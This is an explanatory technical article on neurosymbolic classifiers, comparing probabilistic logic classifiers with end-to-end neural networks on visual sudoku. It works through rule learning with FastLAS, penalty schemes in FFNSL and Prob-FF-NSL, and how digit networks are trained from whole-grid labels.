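# Probabilistic logic classifiers compared with end-to-end neural networks on structured tasks

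## What is a probabilistic logic classifier, and what is it an alternative to?

A probabilistic logic classifier is a machine-learning system that labels an input in two steps. First, a neural network predicts human-readable facts about the input, such as "this cell holds a 4" or "this x-ray shows a bone spur", and gives each one a probability. Explicit logical rules then turn these uncertain facts, which researchers call concepts, into a label. The usual alternative is an end-to-end neural network, which maps the raw input directly to the label and need not predict any concepts first. Work that combines neural networks with logic belongs to the field of neurosymbolic AI.

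Parać (2022), in *Automatic Concept Extraction and Its Use in Explaining Video Classification*, reports that a logic-based classifier beat end-to-end networks on sudoku grids and clips of baseball games, although the paper starts from the common view that readable models are less accurate. Cunnington, Law and colleagues (2021), in *FFNSL*, reported that a similar system outperformed tree-based and purely neural baselines on four tasks, including sudoku. Sudoku grids are the main test case in this line of work.

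### One grid, two designs

The task is to decide, from images of the digits in a filled sudoku grid, whether any row, column or block repeats a digit. A 4×4 grid uses the digits 1 to 4 and has 16 cells, with four 2×2 blocks. A 9×9 grid uses 1 to 9 and has 81 cells, with nine 3×3 blocks. *A-NeSI* (2022), which introduces a method for approximate reasoning of this type, restates the check as a list of pairs of cells that must hold different digits because they share a row, column or block. Counting each pair once, there are 56 pairs in the small grid and 810 in the large one. The grid is invalid if any pair holds the same digit twice.

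The studies differ in how they build the grids. Cunnington and colleagues allow blank cells and skip them, so each input is a sequence of at most 16 or 81 digit images with their positions. Augustine, Pryor and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Sudoku Puzzle Classification*, use completed grids for their benchmark, ViSudo-PC. They make invalid grids by replacing the image in one cell of a valid grid or swapping two cells, sometimes repeating the operation, so an invalid grid may differ from a valid one in a single cell. Both groups take digit images from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, though ViSudo-PC also offers letters, clothing and Japanese characters.

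Here is a 4×4 grid that Cunnington and colleagues use as a worked example. Each number stands for a handwritten image.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2 | | 4 | 1 |
| Row 2 | | | | |
| Row 3 | | 3 | | |
| Row 4 | | | 4 | |

The grid is invalid, because column 3 contains two 4s.

An end-to-end network would take the pixels of all the cells and output one number, the probability that the grid is valid. The network that Augustine and colleagues use as a baseline passes the images through three convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the picture, and then through several fully connected layers. Training adjusts all the weights together until the output matches the valid and invalid labels. To do well, the network has to learn both when two handwritten digits are the same and which cells share a column, but no layer has to contain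 anything that corresponds to "4" or to "column 3". *NeuPSL* (2022), which describes one of the logic-based systems tested on this benchmark, includes a pixels-to-label network to check whether a neural model can learn the rules of sudoku.

The two-stage classifier first runs a digit network on each image separately, which outputs a probability for each of the four digits. In the worked example, the top probabilities are 0.88 for the 2, 0.93 for the upper 4, 0.87 for the 1, 0.97 for the 3 and 0.99 for the lower 4. The positions of the cells are already known. A rule then labels the grid invalid if two different cells in one column hold the same digit. Column 3 contains both 4s, so the grid is labeled "invalid", and anyone can trace that label back to those two cells.

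Cunnington and colleagues keep only the most likely digit in each cell before they apply the rules. A fully probabilistic method keeps the digit probabilities and uses them when it applies the rules. If errors on the two images are independent, both are 4s with probability 0.93 × 0.99, or about 0.92, so the grid is invalid with probability at least 0.92.

### Why naming the concepts is not enough

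The idea of predicting a label through named concepts is older than its combination with logic. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the design its current name and writes the prediction as $f(g(x))$, where $g$ maps the input $x$ to a list of concepts and $f$ maps the concepts to the label. The concepts are called a bottleneck because the label depends on the input only through them. Training requires examples with both concept labels and final labels, but at test time the model needs only the input.

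They tested bottleneck models on two tasks. In the first, the model predicted ten clinical findings from a knee x-ray, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and used them to predict the severity of arthritis. In the second, it predicted 112 attributes of a bird in a photograph, such as wing colour, and used them to identify the species from 200 options. The best bottleneck models had a slightly lower error than the standard network on x-rays (0.418 against 0.441, as root mean square error) and a slightly higher one on birds (19.9% misclassified against 17.5%). This was a real improvement on earlier concept-based models, which had done enough worse than end-to-end networks to suggest that using concepts generally reduced accuracy. However, training the bottleneck models required data annotated with the concepts. *CHOQOLATE* (2026) notes that later bottleneck models have dropped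 that requirement by using networks trained to match images with text.

A user of such a model can look up whether it predicted a bone spur, overwrite that prediction, and see how the severity grade changes. Koh and colleagues call this an intervention. But the user can't look up how the ten findings combine. For x-rays, $f$ is a three-layer neural network. For birds, it is a single linear layer, which is simpler but still has 22,400 weights, counting one for each pair of attribute and species.

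In Parać's example of how this goes wrong, a network for baseball clips outputs the label "out" whenever a certain concept has a value above 0.2. A value of 0.2 would normally count as "probably absent", so a list of the concepts detected in the clip would omit the one that determined the label. Attention weights don't fix this, because they show how heavily each concept counts but not what condition the network applies. To fix it, Parać keeps the neural $g$ and replaces $f$ with logical rules. A probabilistic logic classifier can thus be described as a concept bottleneck model whose second half is a set of rules.

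### The probability of a label

A logical rule consists of a conclusion and some conditions, and the conclusion holds whenever all the conditions do. A fact is a rule with no conditions. Trimmed of redundant conditions and with its variables renamed, one of the rules that Parać's system produced for sudoku looks like this, where ":-" means "if":

`invalid :- col(A, K), col(B, K), value(A, N), value(B, N), neq(A, B).`

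The grid is invalid if two different cells, A and B, in column K both hold the digit N.

Ordinary logic treats a fact as either true or false, whereas probabilistic logic attaches a probability to each uncertain fact. The survey *From statistical relational to neurosymbolic artificial intelligence* (Marra, Dumančić et al., 2024) illustrates this with a house alarm. A burglary has probability 0.1, an earthquake has probability 0.05, and either one sets off the alarm. Each way of fixing the facts as true or false is a possible world. The probability of the alarm is the sum of the probabilities of the worlds in which it rings: 0.005 for both causes, 0.095 for a burglary alone and 0.045 for an earthquake alone, which makes 0.145.

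A probabilistic logic classifier performs the same sum, except that a neural network computes the probabilities afresh for each input. Let $\mathbf{c} = (c_1, \dots, c_n)$ be one complete assignment of values to the concepts, let $p_i(c_i \mid x)$ be the probability that the network gives to value $c_i$ for concept $i$, and let $R(\mathbf{c})$ be the label that the rules return for that assignment. Then

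$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{\mathbf{c}\,:\,R(\mathbf{c})=y} \; \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i(c_i \mid x).$$

The probability of label $y$ is the sum of the probabilities of all the concept assignments that the rules map to $y$. *DPNL* (Valentin, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) gives essentially this definition. Systems in this family differ in whether they compute the sum exactly, approximate it, or use a softer version of logic instead.

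The smallest useful case has two cells in one row and two possible digits. Suppose the network assigns the digits 1 and 2 probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 in the left cell, and 0.2 and 0.8 in the right cell.

| Left cell | Right cell | Probability | Label under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | same |
| 1 | 2 | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | different |
| 2 | 1 | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | different |
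| 2 | 2 | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | same |

The chance that the cells differ is 1 − (0.18 + 0.08) = 0.74. A system that took the most likely digit in each cell would get 1 and 2, answer "different", and discard the 26% chance that they match.

With two cells and two digits, both methods always pick the same label, and the sum only adds a measure of doubt. On a full grid they can disagree. Take a valid, completed 9×9 grid and suppose the network gives the correct digit 0.99 in every cell. The likeliest digits form a valid grid, so the answer is "valid". The sum comes out differently. Changing any one digit in a completed valid grid creates a repeat, and the combinations of errors that would preserve validity are too improbable to matter, so the probability of "valid" is about 0.99 multiplied by itself 81 times, or 0.44. With a threshold of one half, the classifier labels the grid invalid. (On a 4×4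 grid the same confidence gives 0.85.)

This happens because multiplying the $p_i$ together assumes that the concepts are independent given the input, meaning that once we have the images, knowing the digit in one cell doesn't help us predict the digit in another. So the formula can't account for the fact that somebody built these grids so that, say, half of them have no repeats. Someone who knew that, and had 81 readings at 99% confidence that together formed a valid grid, would be nearly certain that the grid was valid.

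Assuming independence makes the model much simpler. For a 4×4 grid, the network has to output only 64 probabilities, whereas a fully general model would need one for each of the 4.3 billion ways to fill the grid. In *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024) argue that the assumption does more harm than people had thought. In their traffic-light example, a network is uncertain whether the red or the green lamp is on, and a rule forbids both at once. Under independence, the rule holds with probability $1 - p(\text{red})\,p(\text{green})$, which reaches 1 only if one of the two probabilities is zero. Training on the rule alone therefore pushes the probability of one particular lamp towards zero, with no evidence about which lamp is off. An independent model cannot represent the reasonable belief that exactly one lamp is on, with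 even odds for each. Van Krieken and colleagues prove that the same bias towards overconfidence holds for logical constraints in general.

*Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* disputes this. That reply (2025) traces the result to a non-standard training loss that leaves out negative examples, and reports experiments in which the assumption helped learning. I̶t̶ 

leaves the arithmetic of the traffic light as it was, since a product of two probabilities still can't express "exactly one of these, at even odds". The dispute is over whether that limit harms training in practice. Sudoku validity data contain invalid grids as well as valid ones, so the omission that the reply objects to need not arise there.

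The formula also assumes that, once the concepts are fixed, the image provides no further information about the label. Parać makes the same assumption when deriving this sum. The assumption holds by definition for sudoku, but for an x-ray or a baseball clip it depends on whether the list of concepts is complete.

### Which half the system learns

The formula combines concept probabilities with rules. Some of the sudoku studies supply the probabilities, and others supply the rules.

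Cunnington and colleagues, and later Parać, start from a digit network already trained on labelled digits. They also supply background knowledge about the grid's layout, such as which cells share a row. The system has to find the rules from grids marked valid or invalid. It uses inductive logic programming, a family of methods that search for logical rules consistent with labelled examples. In the runs where Parać's rules correctly classified every test grid whose digits had been read correctly, the system had returned three rules, one each for rows, columns and blocks.

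In the ViSudo-PC benchmark, Augustine and colleagues forbid any use of cell labels. The logic-based systems tested on it have the rules of sudoku built in, but their digit network has to learn to tell digits apart using only the label on each whole grid, valid or invalid. This makes the digits latent concepts, meaning concepts that have no labels in the training data. The network can learn them because the probability of the grid's label is a sum of products of the network's outputs. As Valentin and colleagues point out, an error in the predicted label can therefore be converted into a correction to the digit probabilities in each cell.

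Good accuracy is evidence that a system can recover the rules of sudoku once it can recognise digits, in the group with learned rules, or that it can learn to recognise digits once it has the rules, in the group with latent digits. In both groups, the logic-based classifier starts with either digit recognition or the rules, while a network trained only on pixels and grid labels starts with neither.

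The word "interpretable" also applies only to the rules. Someone who knows sudoku can check Parać's three rules against the definition of a valid grid in a minute or two. If the designers supplied the rules, their readability is unsurprising, because a person wrote them. Whether or not the designers supplied the rules, the digit network is as opaque as any other neural network. Suppose it classified the lower 4 in the example grid as a 1. The rules would return "valid". A person who compared the intermediate digits with the image could find the error, correct it and recompute the label, but the rules wouldn't explain why the network mistook that 4 for a 1.

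## How are rules learned from uncertain concepts?

Suppose the digit network classifies the lower 4 in the example grid as a 1, and this grid is a training example. The grid now contains no repeated digit but is still labelled "invalid", so it contradicts the correct rules of sudoku. A learner that had to agree with every example would reject those rules or add an exception for this grid. Parać and Cunnington et al. both avoid this by attaching a penalty to each example. The learner may leave an example unexplained, but the penalty then counts against the rules it returns. The two systems differ in how they turn the network's confidence into penalties.

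### Answer set programming

Both systems write their rules in answer set programming, a logic programming language in which the solutions to a program are sets of facts called answer sets. A program without negation has one answer set, which consists of everything that follows from its facts and rules. Negation complicates this because the condition "not p" holds when p is missing from the answer set, so evaluating it requires already knowing the answer set.

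The definition gets out of this circle by guessing and checking. Take a candidate set of facts. Delete every rule that has a condition "not p" where p is in the candidate, then delete the "not" conditions from the rules that remain. If the simplified program yields exactly the candidate, the candidate is an answer set. Parać illustrates the language with a coin, which in shortened form needs one fact and two rules:

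`coin.`
`heads :- coin, not tails.`
`tails :- coin, not heads.`

The candidate {coin, heads} removes the "tails" rule and reduces the "heads" rule to "heads if coin". "Coin" and "heads" both follow, so this candidate is an answer set, as is {coin, tails} for the same reason. The candidate {coin, heads, tails} fails because it removes both rules, and only "coin" follows.

A classifier should return one label, so Parać excludes programs that don't. The sudoku program has a fixed rule, `valid :- not invalid`, and the learner only has to learn what makes a grid invalid. Each grid then has exactly one answer set, containing exactly one of the two labels.

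### What FastLAS searches for

For sudoku, both systems use a rule learner called FastLAS. It takes background knowledge, a description of the allowed rules, labelled examples and a scoring function, and returns the set of rules with the lowest score (Law, Russo and colleagues, *FastLAS*, 2020).

In Cunnington and colleagues' main version of the task, the background knowledge lists the row, column and block of every cell and defines when two cells are different. Every learned rule must conclude "invalid", and its conditions may mention a cell's digit, row, column or block, or require two cells to be different. A rule may use at most four variables. That leaves FastLAS with 2,350 candidate rules. Any set of them is a possible hypothesis, so there are $2^{2350}$ hypotheses. The search is still less open than that number suggests, because all five kinds of condition appear in the correct rules,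 leaving FastLAS no irrelevant kinds to discard.

A harder version of the 4×4 task left out the facts about rows, columns and blocks. The learner had only the coordinates of each cell and a test based on whole-number division. It could still express "same block", because two coordinates fall in the same half of the grid if both give the same result when you subtract 1, divide by 2 and round down.

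The score of a hypothesis $H$ is

$$\text{score}(H) = |H| + \sum_{e\ \text{not covered by}\ H} \text{penalty}(e).$$

Here $|H|$ is the length of the hypothesis $H$, counting each rule's conclusion and conditions. $H$ covers an example if its rules, the background knowledge and the digits in the grid together produce the right label.

The correct hypothesis has three rules with six parts each, so its length is 18. An empty hypothesis has length 0 and labels every grid valid. In Cunnington and colleagues' smaller training set, which has 160 valid and 160 invalid grids, it would leave all the invalid grids uncovered. At about 100 per grid, the penalty would be about 16,000, far more than the 18 points saved on length. Dropping a necessary condition adds just as large a penalty. Without the condition that the two cells are different, a cell can match itself, so any grid containing a digit becomes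 invalid. Length mostly decides between hypotheses that cover the same examples, such as a rule with a redundant condition and the same rule without it.

FastLAS builds candidate rules from the examples rather than trying all the hypotheses one by one. For each example, it first builds the most specific allowed rules that derive the label, including every condition that holds. It then looks for shorter rules that these have in common, so that "p if q and r" and "p if q and s" yield "p if q". Next, it removes further conditions from each rule to lower the score, as long as the result doesn't contradict an example that the user has marked as certain. An answer set solver then picks the best combination of the remaining rules. Law and colleagues prove that this procedure always finds a hypothesis with the lowest possible score.

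The value of that guarantee depends on the quality of the examples and their penalties. Cunnington and colleagues rotated all the training images by 90 degrees, which made the digit network misclassify most of them. One of the rules FastLAS then returned for 4×4 grids was that a grid is invalid if two cells in the same column are in different blocks. The resulting hypothesis labelled every grid invalid.

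FastLAS also gains speed by restricting what it can learn. The original version can only define the label given in the examples. It can't learn recursive rules, and each example must have a single answer set. An older system, ILASP, is more general but handles large sets of candidate rules less well. Cunnington and colleagues needed ILASP for a card game in which the highest card of the first player's suit wins. ILASP learned an intermediate concept that amounts to "this player is beaten", and a rule that the winner is a player who isn't beaten. According to the *FastLAS* project page, a second release in 2021 removed some of the restrictions.

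### FFNSL uses one penalty per grid

Cunnington and colleagues call their system FFNSL, short for Feed-Forward Neural-Symbolic Learner. It takes the most likely digit in each cell and treats it as a fact. It then sets the confidence $W$ of the whole example to the lowest confidence among those digits, and calculates a penalty from it:

$$W = \min_i \max_k p_i(k), \qquad \text{penalty} = \lfloor 100W \rfloor + 1,$$

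where $p_i(k)$ is the probability that the network gives to digit $k$ in cell $i$. The brackets mean rounding down, since FastLAS needs whole numbers, and adding 1 keeps the penalty above zero.

In the example grid, the lowest of the five confidences is 0.87, so the penalty is 87 + 1 = 88. FastLAS receives one example containing five facts (such as "row 1, column 3 holds a 4"), the label "invalid" and the penalty. It receives no information about the network's other candidate digits for those cells.

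Taking the minimum is a standard way to combine statements with "and" in fuzzy logic, which works with degrees of truth. The probability that the network classified every digit correctly is instead the product of the five confidences, or about 0.68, if errors are independent. The two values can differ enormously on a large grid. A 9×9 grid gets the same penalty of 61 whether one digit is at 0.6 and the other 80 are certain, or all 81 are at 0.6. The network has a 60% chance of getting the whole grid right in the first case and about one chance in $10^{18}$ in the second.

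The penalties also can't vary much. On a 4×4 grid, if the probabilities of the four digits add up to 1, the largest is at least 0.25. The penalty is therefore between 26 and 101, so even a grid that the network can't read at all counts about a quarter as much as one it reads with certainty.

Cunnington and colleagues compared these penalties with a version that gave every example the same penalty. They focused on training sets with so many rotated images that the learned rules had begun to deteriorate (80–96% of examples for 4×4 grids and 95–99% for 9×9). Over 50 runs, the confidence-based penalties led to more accurate rules.

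In the card game, a standard network's confidence made almost no difference on most of the unfamiliar decks. On one of them, the network was at least 95% confident in 96% of its predictions but classified only 7% of the cards correctly. A network trained to estimate its own uncertainty gave more useful penalties, particularly on the hardest deck. The method therefore depends on the network becoming less confident when it's wrong, which standard networks often don't do on unfamiliar images.

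### Prob-FF-NSL uses a hundred samples per grid

Parać's system, Prob-FF-NSL, keeps the less likely digits and tries to derive the penalties from probability theory. It aims to find the hypothesis under which the training labels are most probable. Let $x_e$ be the digit probabilities for grid $e$, $y_e$ the grid's label, and $z$ one complete assignment of digits to the grid's cells.

If the labels are independent of each other given the hypothesis and the digit probabilities, the probability of all the labels is a product with one factor per grid. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum without changing which hypothesis comes out best:

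$$\ln p(y \mid H, X) = \sum_e \ln p(y_e \mid H, x_e).$$

The probability for each grid is an average over the possible digit assignments:

$$p(y_e \mid H, x_e) = \sum_z p(z \mid x_e)\, p(y_e \mid z, H).$$

This is the same sum that defines a probabilistic logic classifier, except that Parać allows labels to be wrong with probability $\varepsilon = 0.01$. If the rules produce the label $y_e$ from the digits $z$, $p(y_e \mid z, H)$ is 0.99, and otherwise it is 0.01. Without this, a single grid that contradicted the rules under every assignment would give the hypothesis a probability of zero.

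FastLAS can't use this formula directly. It can only add up penalties for uncovered examples, whereas here a sum over assignments sits inside a logarithm. Parać deals with this by moving the logarithm inside the average:

$$\ln \sum_z p(z \mid x_e)\, p(y_e \mid z, H) \;\approx\; \sum_z p(z \mid x_e) \ln p(y_e \mid z, H).$$

There are far too many assignments to list, so the system estimates the right-hand side from $I = 100$ random samples. In each sample it draws a digit for every cell according to the network's probabilities. A sample that the hypothesis covers contributes $\ln 0.99$ to the average, and one that it doesn't cover contributes $\ln 0.01$. Subtracting the constant $\ln 0.99$ and reversing the sign gives a cost of 0 for a covered sample. For an uncovered one, the cost is

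$$\frac{1}{I}\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon} = \frac{\ln 99}{100} \approx 0.046.$$

FastLAS accepts only whole numbers, so Parać multiplies everything by $K = 1000$ and rounds:

$$\text{penalty} = \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{K}{I}\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\right) = \mathrm{round}(45.95) = 46.$$

In the example grid, about 68 of the 100 samples would contain the five correct digits. The system merges identical samples and adds up their penalties, so these would become a single example with a penalty of 68 × 46 = 3,128. The other samples would each have at least one wrong digit, but often this wouldn't change the label. About 92 samples would contain both 4s, and the correct rules label all of those "invalid". At most about eight samples would be left uncovered, for a total penalty of about 368 out of a possible 4,600. FFNSL, by contrast, either covers this grid or incurs the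 whole penalty of 88.

FFNSL gives doubtful grids smaller penalties, whereas Prob-FF-NSL gives every grid the same total weight of 4,600 and represents doubt as disagreement among the samples.

### The approximation can pick the wrong hypothesis

The weak point in the derivation is moving the logarithm inside the average. Parać justifies this with Jensen's inequality, a theorem about averages of curved functions, but reverses the inequality. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, but Parać writes in the thesis that it is at most that.

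This mistake doesn't affect the algorithm, because Parać then assumes that the two sides are nearly equal. The correct version is more favourable to the method, because it means the approximation can only underestimate the log-likelihood. A hypothesis that does well on the approximation must therefore also have a high likelihood. But the two sides can still be far apart.

Let $c$ be the share of a grid's samples that a hypothesis covers. If the samples are representative, the exact log-likelihood for that grid is $\ln(0.01 + 0.98c)$. Parać's approximation is $c \ln 0.99 + (1-c)\ln 0.01$, which is linear in $c$.

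| Samples covered | Exact log-likelihood | Approximation | Total penalty in FastLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −4.61 | −4.61 | 4,600 |
| 25% | −1.37 | −3.46 | 3,450 |
| 50% | −0.69 | −2.31 | 2,300 |
| 75% | −0.29 | −1.16 | 1,150 |
| 100% | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0 |

The exact and approximate costs are equal when the hypothesis covers none or all of the samples. They differ in between, by as much as 2.1 when it covers about a fifth of them. Covering the first quarter of a grid's samples removes most of the exact cost but only a quarter of the approximate cost.

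This can change which hypothesis is chosen. Suppose that, of two grids, hypothesis A covers every sample of one and none of the other, while hypothesis B covers half the samples of each. Both leave 100 samples uncovered, so FastLAS gives them the same penalty, 4,600. Under the exact likelihood, the labels have probability 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01, given A and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 given B, so they are about 25 times as likely under B.

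The approximation can also reverse the ranking of A and B. If A covered ten samples of the second grid as well, its penalty would fall to 4,140 and FastLAS would choose it over B. But its exact likelihood would rise only to about 0.11, less than half of B's.

The exact formula favours B because the 100 samples are alternative readings of the same grid, and only one reading can be right. A hypothesis that covers half of them has an even chance of fitting the real digits, while one that covers none can only be right if the label is wrong. Adding up penalties instead treats the samples as 100 small, separate grids.

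How much this matters depends on how certain the digit network is. If it is almost certain of every digit, a grid's samples are nearly all identical, so a hypothesis covers nearly all of them or nearly none, and the approximation is accurate. But every grid then turns into one example with a penalty of about 4,600, and the method differs little from giving every example the same penalty. The samples add the most information when the network is unsure, but the approximation can also be poor then.

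Despite the flaw, Prob-FF-NSL found the correct sudoku rules even with most of the training grids rotated, although it did slightly worse than FFNSL. Parać suggests the small gap could be due to chance in the sampling, and notes that FFNSL gives more weight to grids with unrotated digits. The experiments don't test the effect of the approximation on its own.

### A prior over rules, and an order for labels

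So far, the penalty of 46 doesn't affect which hypothesis is chosen. If every uncovered sample has the same penalty and rules have none, any other positive number would give the same result. The size of the penalty starts to matter once rules are penalized too.

Parać sets that cost with a prior, which says how plausible each hypothesis is before the system looks at the examples. FastLAS lets users define their own cost for a hypothesis, provided that it's a sum of separate costs for each rule. Parać's prior meets this condition by assuming that each allowed rule $r$ belongs to the hypothesis with probability $q_r$, independently of the others. Compared with an empty hypothesis, including the rule then costs

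$$K \ln \frac{1-q_r}{q_r}.$$

Parać sets $q_r$ to the number of rules of a given length expected in a good hypothesis, divided by the number of allowed rules of that length. If $q_r$ is one in a hundred, each rule carries a penalty of 1000 × ln 99 = 4,595. This is almost exactly the penalty for leaving all 100 samples of one grid uncovered, so adding such a rule is only worthwhile if it explains the equivalent of at least one more grid. If $q_r$ is one half, the penalty is zero. Above one half it would be negative, which FastLAS's definition of a scoring function doesn't allow.

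Parać chose the expected numbers of rules by experiment, and estimated the number of allowed rules with a formula that is exact only when the conditions contain no variables. The formula is inexact for Sudoku, whose rules contain variables and use the same kind of condition for two different cells, but Parać reports that this didn't hurt performance.

Such a prior doesn't necessarily favour short rules, since its penalty for a rule depends on how many rules of that length exist and how many of them one expects to use. This may be why Parać's sudoku rules include both the condition that cell A differs from cell B and the condition that B differs from A. The rules that Cunnington and colleagues print, which were learned with a penalty for each condition, include only one of the two.

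Parać also extends the method to tasks with more than two labels. The designer orders the labels, and the program returns the first one whose conditions hold. If none do, it returns the last label. In Parać's example, the labels in order are "conflict" (one cell contains two digits), "invalid" and "valid". The program always returns exactly one label, and a person can find it by reading down the list.

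But it also means that a rule can no longer be understood on its own. A rule for "invalid" means that the grid is invalid if the rule's conditions hold and no "conflict" rule applies. With five labels, as in the baseball task, someone checking a rule near the bottom also has to confirm that no rule above it applies.

### Learners that accept probabilities directly

Both systems have to turn probabilities into penalties because answer set programs treat facts as either true or false. Other rule learners work with probabilities directly. One of the best known is ProbFOIL, which learns rules in ProbLog, the probabilistic logic language that Kimmig, Demoen and colleagues describe in *On the Implementation of the Probabilistic Logic Programming Language ProbLog* (2010).

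Marra and colleagues illustrate ProbFOIL with a family example. The task is to learn what "grandparent" means from four cases, in which Abe and Jacqueline are each a grandparent of both Lisa and Bart. The background knowledge consists of facts about who is whose father or mother. ProbFOIL starts with a very general rule and adds conditions one at a time, counting how many positive and negative examples each version covers. It might first find "X is a grandparent of Z if X is the mother of Y and Y is the mother of Z", which covers Jacqueline's two cases and no negative ones. It then learns a probability for that rule, adds the rule to the hypothesis, and repeats the search to explain Abe's two cases. FastLAS instead chooses all its rules together, so it can guarantee the lowest score.

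According to *SkILL* (2015), which introduces another probabilistic rule learner, ProbFOIL can also use uncertain data, with probabilities on both the examples and the background facts. Coverage is then a matter of degree, which Parać describes as the probability of an example given the rules and the background knowledge. Such a learner could in principle use the digit network's output directly, without needing 100 samples per grid.

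Parać rejects ProbFOIL and its extensions because they aren't "nearly scalable enough", and says that their developers had mostly tested them on small sets of examples. Cunnington and colleagues write, more cautiously, that it remains to be shown whether such systems can handle many probabilistic facts and a large number of possible rules.

The concern is reasonable. With every cell filled, 320 grids of size 9×9 would give 233,280 digit probabilities, and the learner would have to work out how each candidate rule changes the probability of each label. But neither study tests a probabilistic rule learner on sudoku, so this is only a prediction about how ProbFOIL would perform.

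Cunnington and colleagues also object that these learners can't handle tasks that require both negation and intermediate concepts, as their card game does. This objection doesn't apply to sudoku, where the correct rules for "invalid" need neither. Running ProbFOIL, at least on the 4×4 grids, would therefore have been useful because it could have shown how much accuracy, if any, the two systems lose by converting probabilities into penalties.

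### Learning the rules and the digits together

FFNSL and Prob-FF-NSL both need a network that can already recognise digits. *Neuro-Symbolic Learning of Answer Set Programs from Raw Data* (Cunnington, Law and colleagues, 2022) removes this requirement with the Neuro-Symbolic Inductive Learner (NSIL), which learns the rules and trains the network at the same time. NSIL is given the list of possible digits and a label for each sequence of images, but no labels for individual digits.

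NSIL alternates between learning rules and training the network. The rule learner proposes a hypothesis, and the network trains to make the correct labels probable under it. This training uses the exact sum over digit assignments and keeps the logarithm outside the sum. NSIL then compares its predictions with the training labels and changes the penalties for the next round of rule learning.

For every combination of digits and label, NSIL keeps two opposing examples, one in which the digits should produce the label and one in which they shouldn't. Each example has a penalty that starts at zero. After each round, NSIL calculates how often it failed to predict each label and divides that failure rate among the digit combinations that currently produce that label.

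In the task of adding two handwritten digits, four pairs add up to 3: 0 and 3, 1 and 2, 2 and 1, and 3 and 0. If the system had the correct addition rule but missed 60% of the examples labelled 3, then for each pair, the example that rules out 3 as the result would get a penalty of 60 / 4 = 15. These penalties would push the learner to change its rule.

The network's confidence has the opposite effect. If the network often predicts 1 and 2 with high confidence for images labelled 3, the system raises the penalty on the example that requires 1 and 2 to produce 3, and lowers the penalty on the opposite example. Cunnington and colleagues multiply the confidences of the individual digits here instead of taking the minimum, as FFNSL did, so a grid with one doubtful digit no longer counts the same as a grid full of them.

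Keeping a pair of examples for every combination is manageable for small problems. Adding two digits involves 100 digit pairs and 19 possible sums, so NSIL needs 1,900 pairs of examples. The experiments cover this kind of arithmetic and a problem about choosing elements so that every set in a collection contains at least one of them. A 4×4 sudoku grid can be filled in 4.3 billion ways and has two possible labels, so the same method would need about 8.6 billion pairs of examples before learning could begin.

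## How can the classifier be trained when nobody labels the digits?

A classifier that is given the rules of sudoku doesn't need the billions of examples that NSIL would need for a 4×4 grid. Only its digit network needs training, and that network learns from the label on each whole grid.

### How one label corrects every cell

In the earlier row of two cells, the network gave the left cell a 0.9 probability of being a 1 and the right cell a 0.2 probability. The cells matched with probability 0.26, which is 0.18 for two 1s plus 0.08 for two 2s. Suppose the training label is that the cells match. Then the network must be giving the wrong digit the higher probability in one of the cells, but the label doesn't show which one.

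Given that the cells match, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.18 / 0.26 = 0.69 that both are 1s. Training should therefore lower the probability of a 1 from 0.9 towards 0.69 in the left cell and raise it from 0.2 towards 0.69 in the right cell. The right cell's probability changes more because the network was less sure of that digit.

Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, makes this correction automatically. It adjusts the network to increase $\ln P(y \mid x)$, the log-probability of the correct label. That probability is a sum of products of the network's outputs, so it has a derivative with respect to each of them. Suppose the network produces a score $s_i(k)$ for digit $k$ in cell $i$ and converts the scores to probabilities with the usual softmax function. The derivative is then

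$$\frac{\partial \ln P(y \mid x)}{\partial s_i(k)} = P(c_i = k \mid x, y) - p_i(k).$$

The first term is the probability of the digit after taking the label into account, and the second is the probability the network gave it before. Training backpropagates the difference to adjust the network's weights. The same digit network classifies every cell, so one 4×4 grid supplies 16 corrections to the same weights.

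A single correction can be wrong. If both cells contain 2s, training on the label "match" still moves the prediction for the right cell towards 1. *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (van Krieken, 2024) gives an example of the same uncertainty, in which a network predicts that a traffic light is both red and green. The derivatives might lower the probability of red, which improves the network only if the light is green. Training relies on the wrong corrections cancelling out over many grids.

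Valid grids give the network more information than invalid ones. A "valid" label on a 4×4 grid means that the digits differ in all 56 pairs of cells that share a row, column or block, while an "invalid" label means only that at least one pair matches. *A-NeSI* therefore predicts little benefit from the invalid grids, although its training loss includes them. Valid grids alone can be enough to train the network. If it has only four possible outputs, it must use each of them once in every row, and it can only do that reliably by giving images of the same digit the same output.

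The grid's label doesn't specify which output should be called "3". As *NeuPSL* points out, the task only requires the network to treat a 3 and a 4 as different symbols, so it can learn the wrong names and still label every grid correctly. This also means that if the network gave all digits equal probability in every cell, no digit would fit the label better than any other, and the network would never start learning. Random initial weights prevent this by making the starting probabilities unequal.

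### Why the sum is hard to compute

Checking one completed 9×9 grid takes at most 810 comparisons, but the sum includes too many grids to check one by one. Valentin and colleagues allow ten possible digits per cell, which gives $10^{81}$ assignments. Allowing only the digits 1 to 9 still leaves about $2 \times 10^{77}$. Exact inference has to account for all of them again at every training step, because the digit probabilities change each time.

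Some tasks have fast ways to compute the sum without listing every assignment. But in general, computing it is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Nobody knows a fast method that works for every set of rules.

Suppose an untrained sudoku network gives each of the nine digits a probability of 1/9 in every cell. All $9^{81}$ assignments are then equally likely, so the probability of "valid" is the number of valid sudoku grids, about $6.7 \times 10^{21}$, divided by $9^{81}$, or about $3 \times 10^{-56}$. Computing this probability exactly amounts to counting all valid sudoku grids.

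Multiplying the probabilities that each pair of cells differs is a shortcut that only approximates the probability that all the cells differ, even for three cells in a row. Suppose each cell is equally likely to hold any of three digits. All the digits differ in 6 of the 27 possible assignments, so the correct probability is 6/27. Any one pair differs with probability 2/3, so the product for the three pairs is 8/27.

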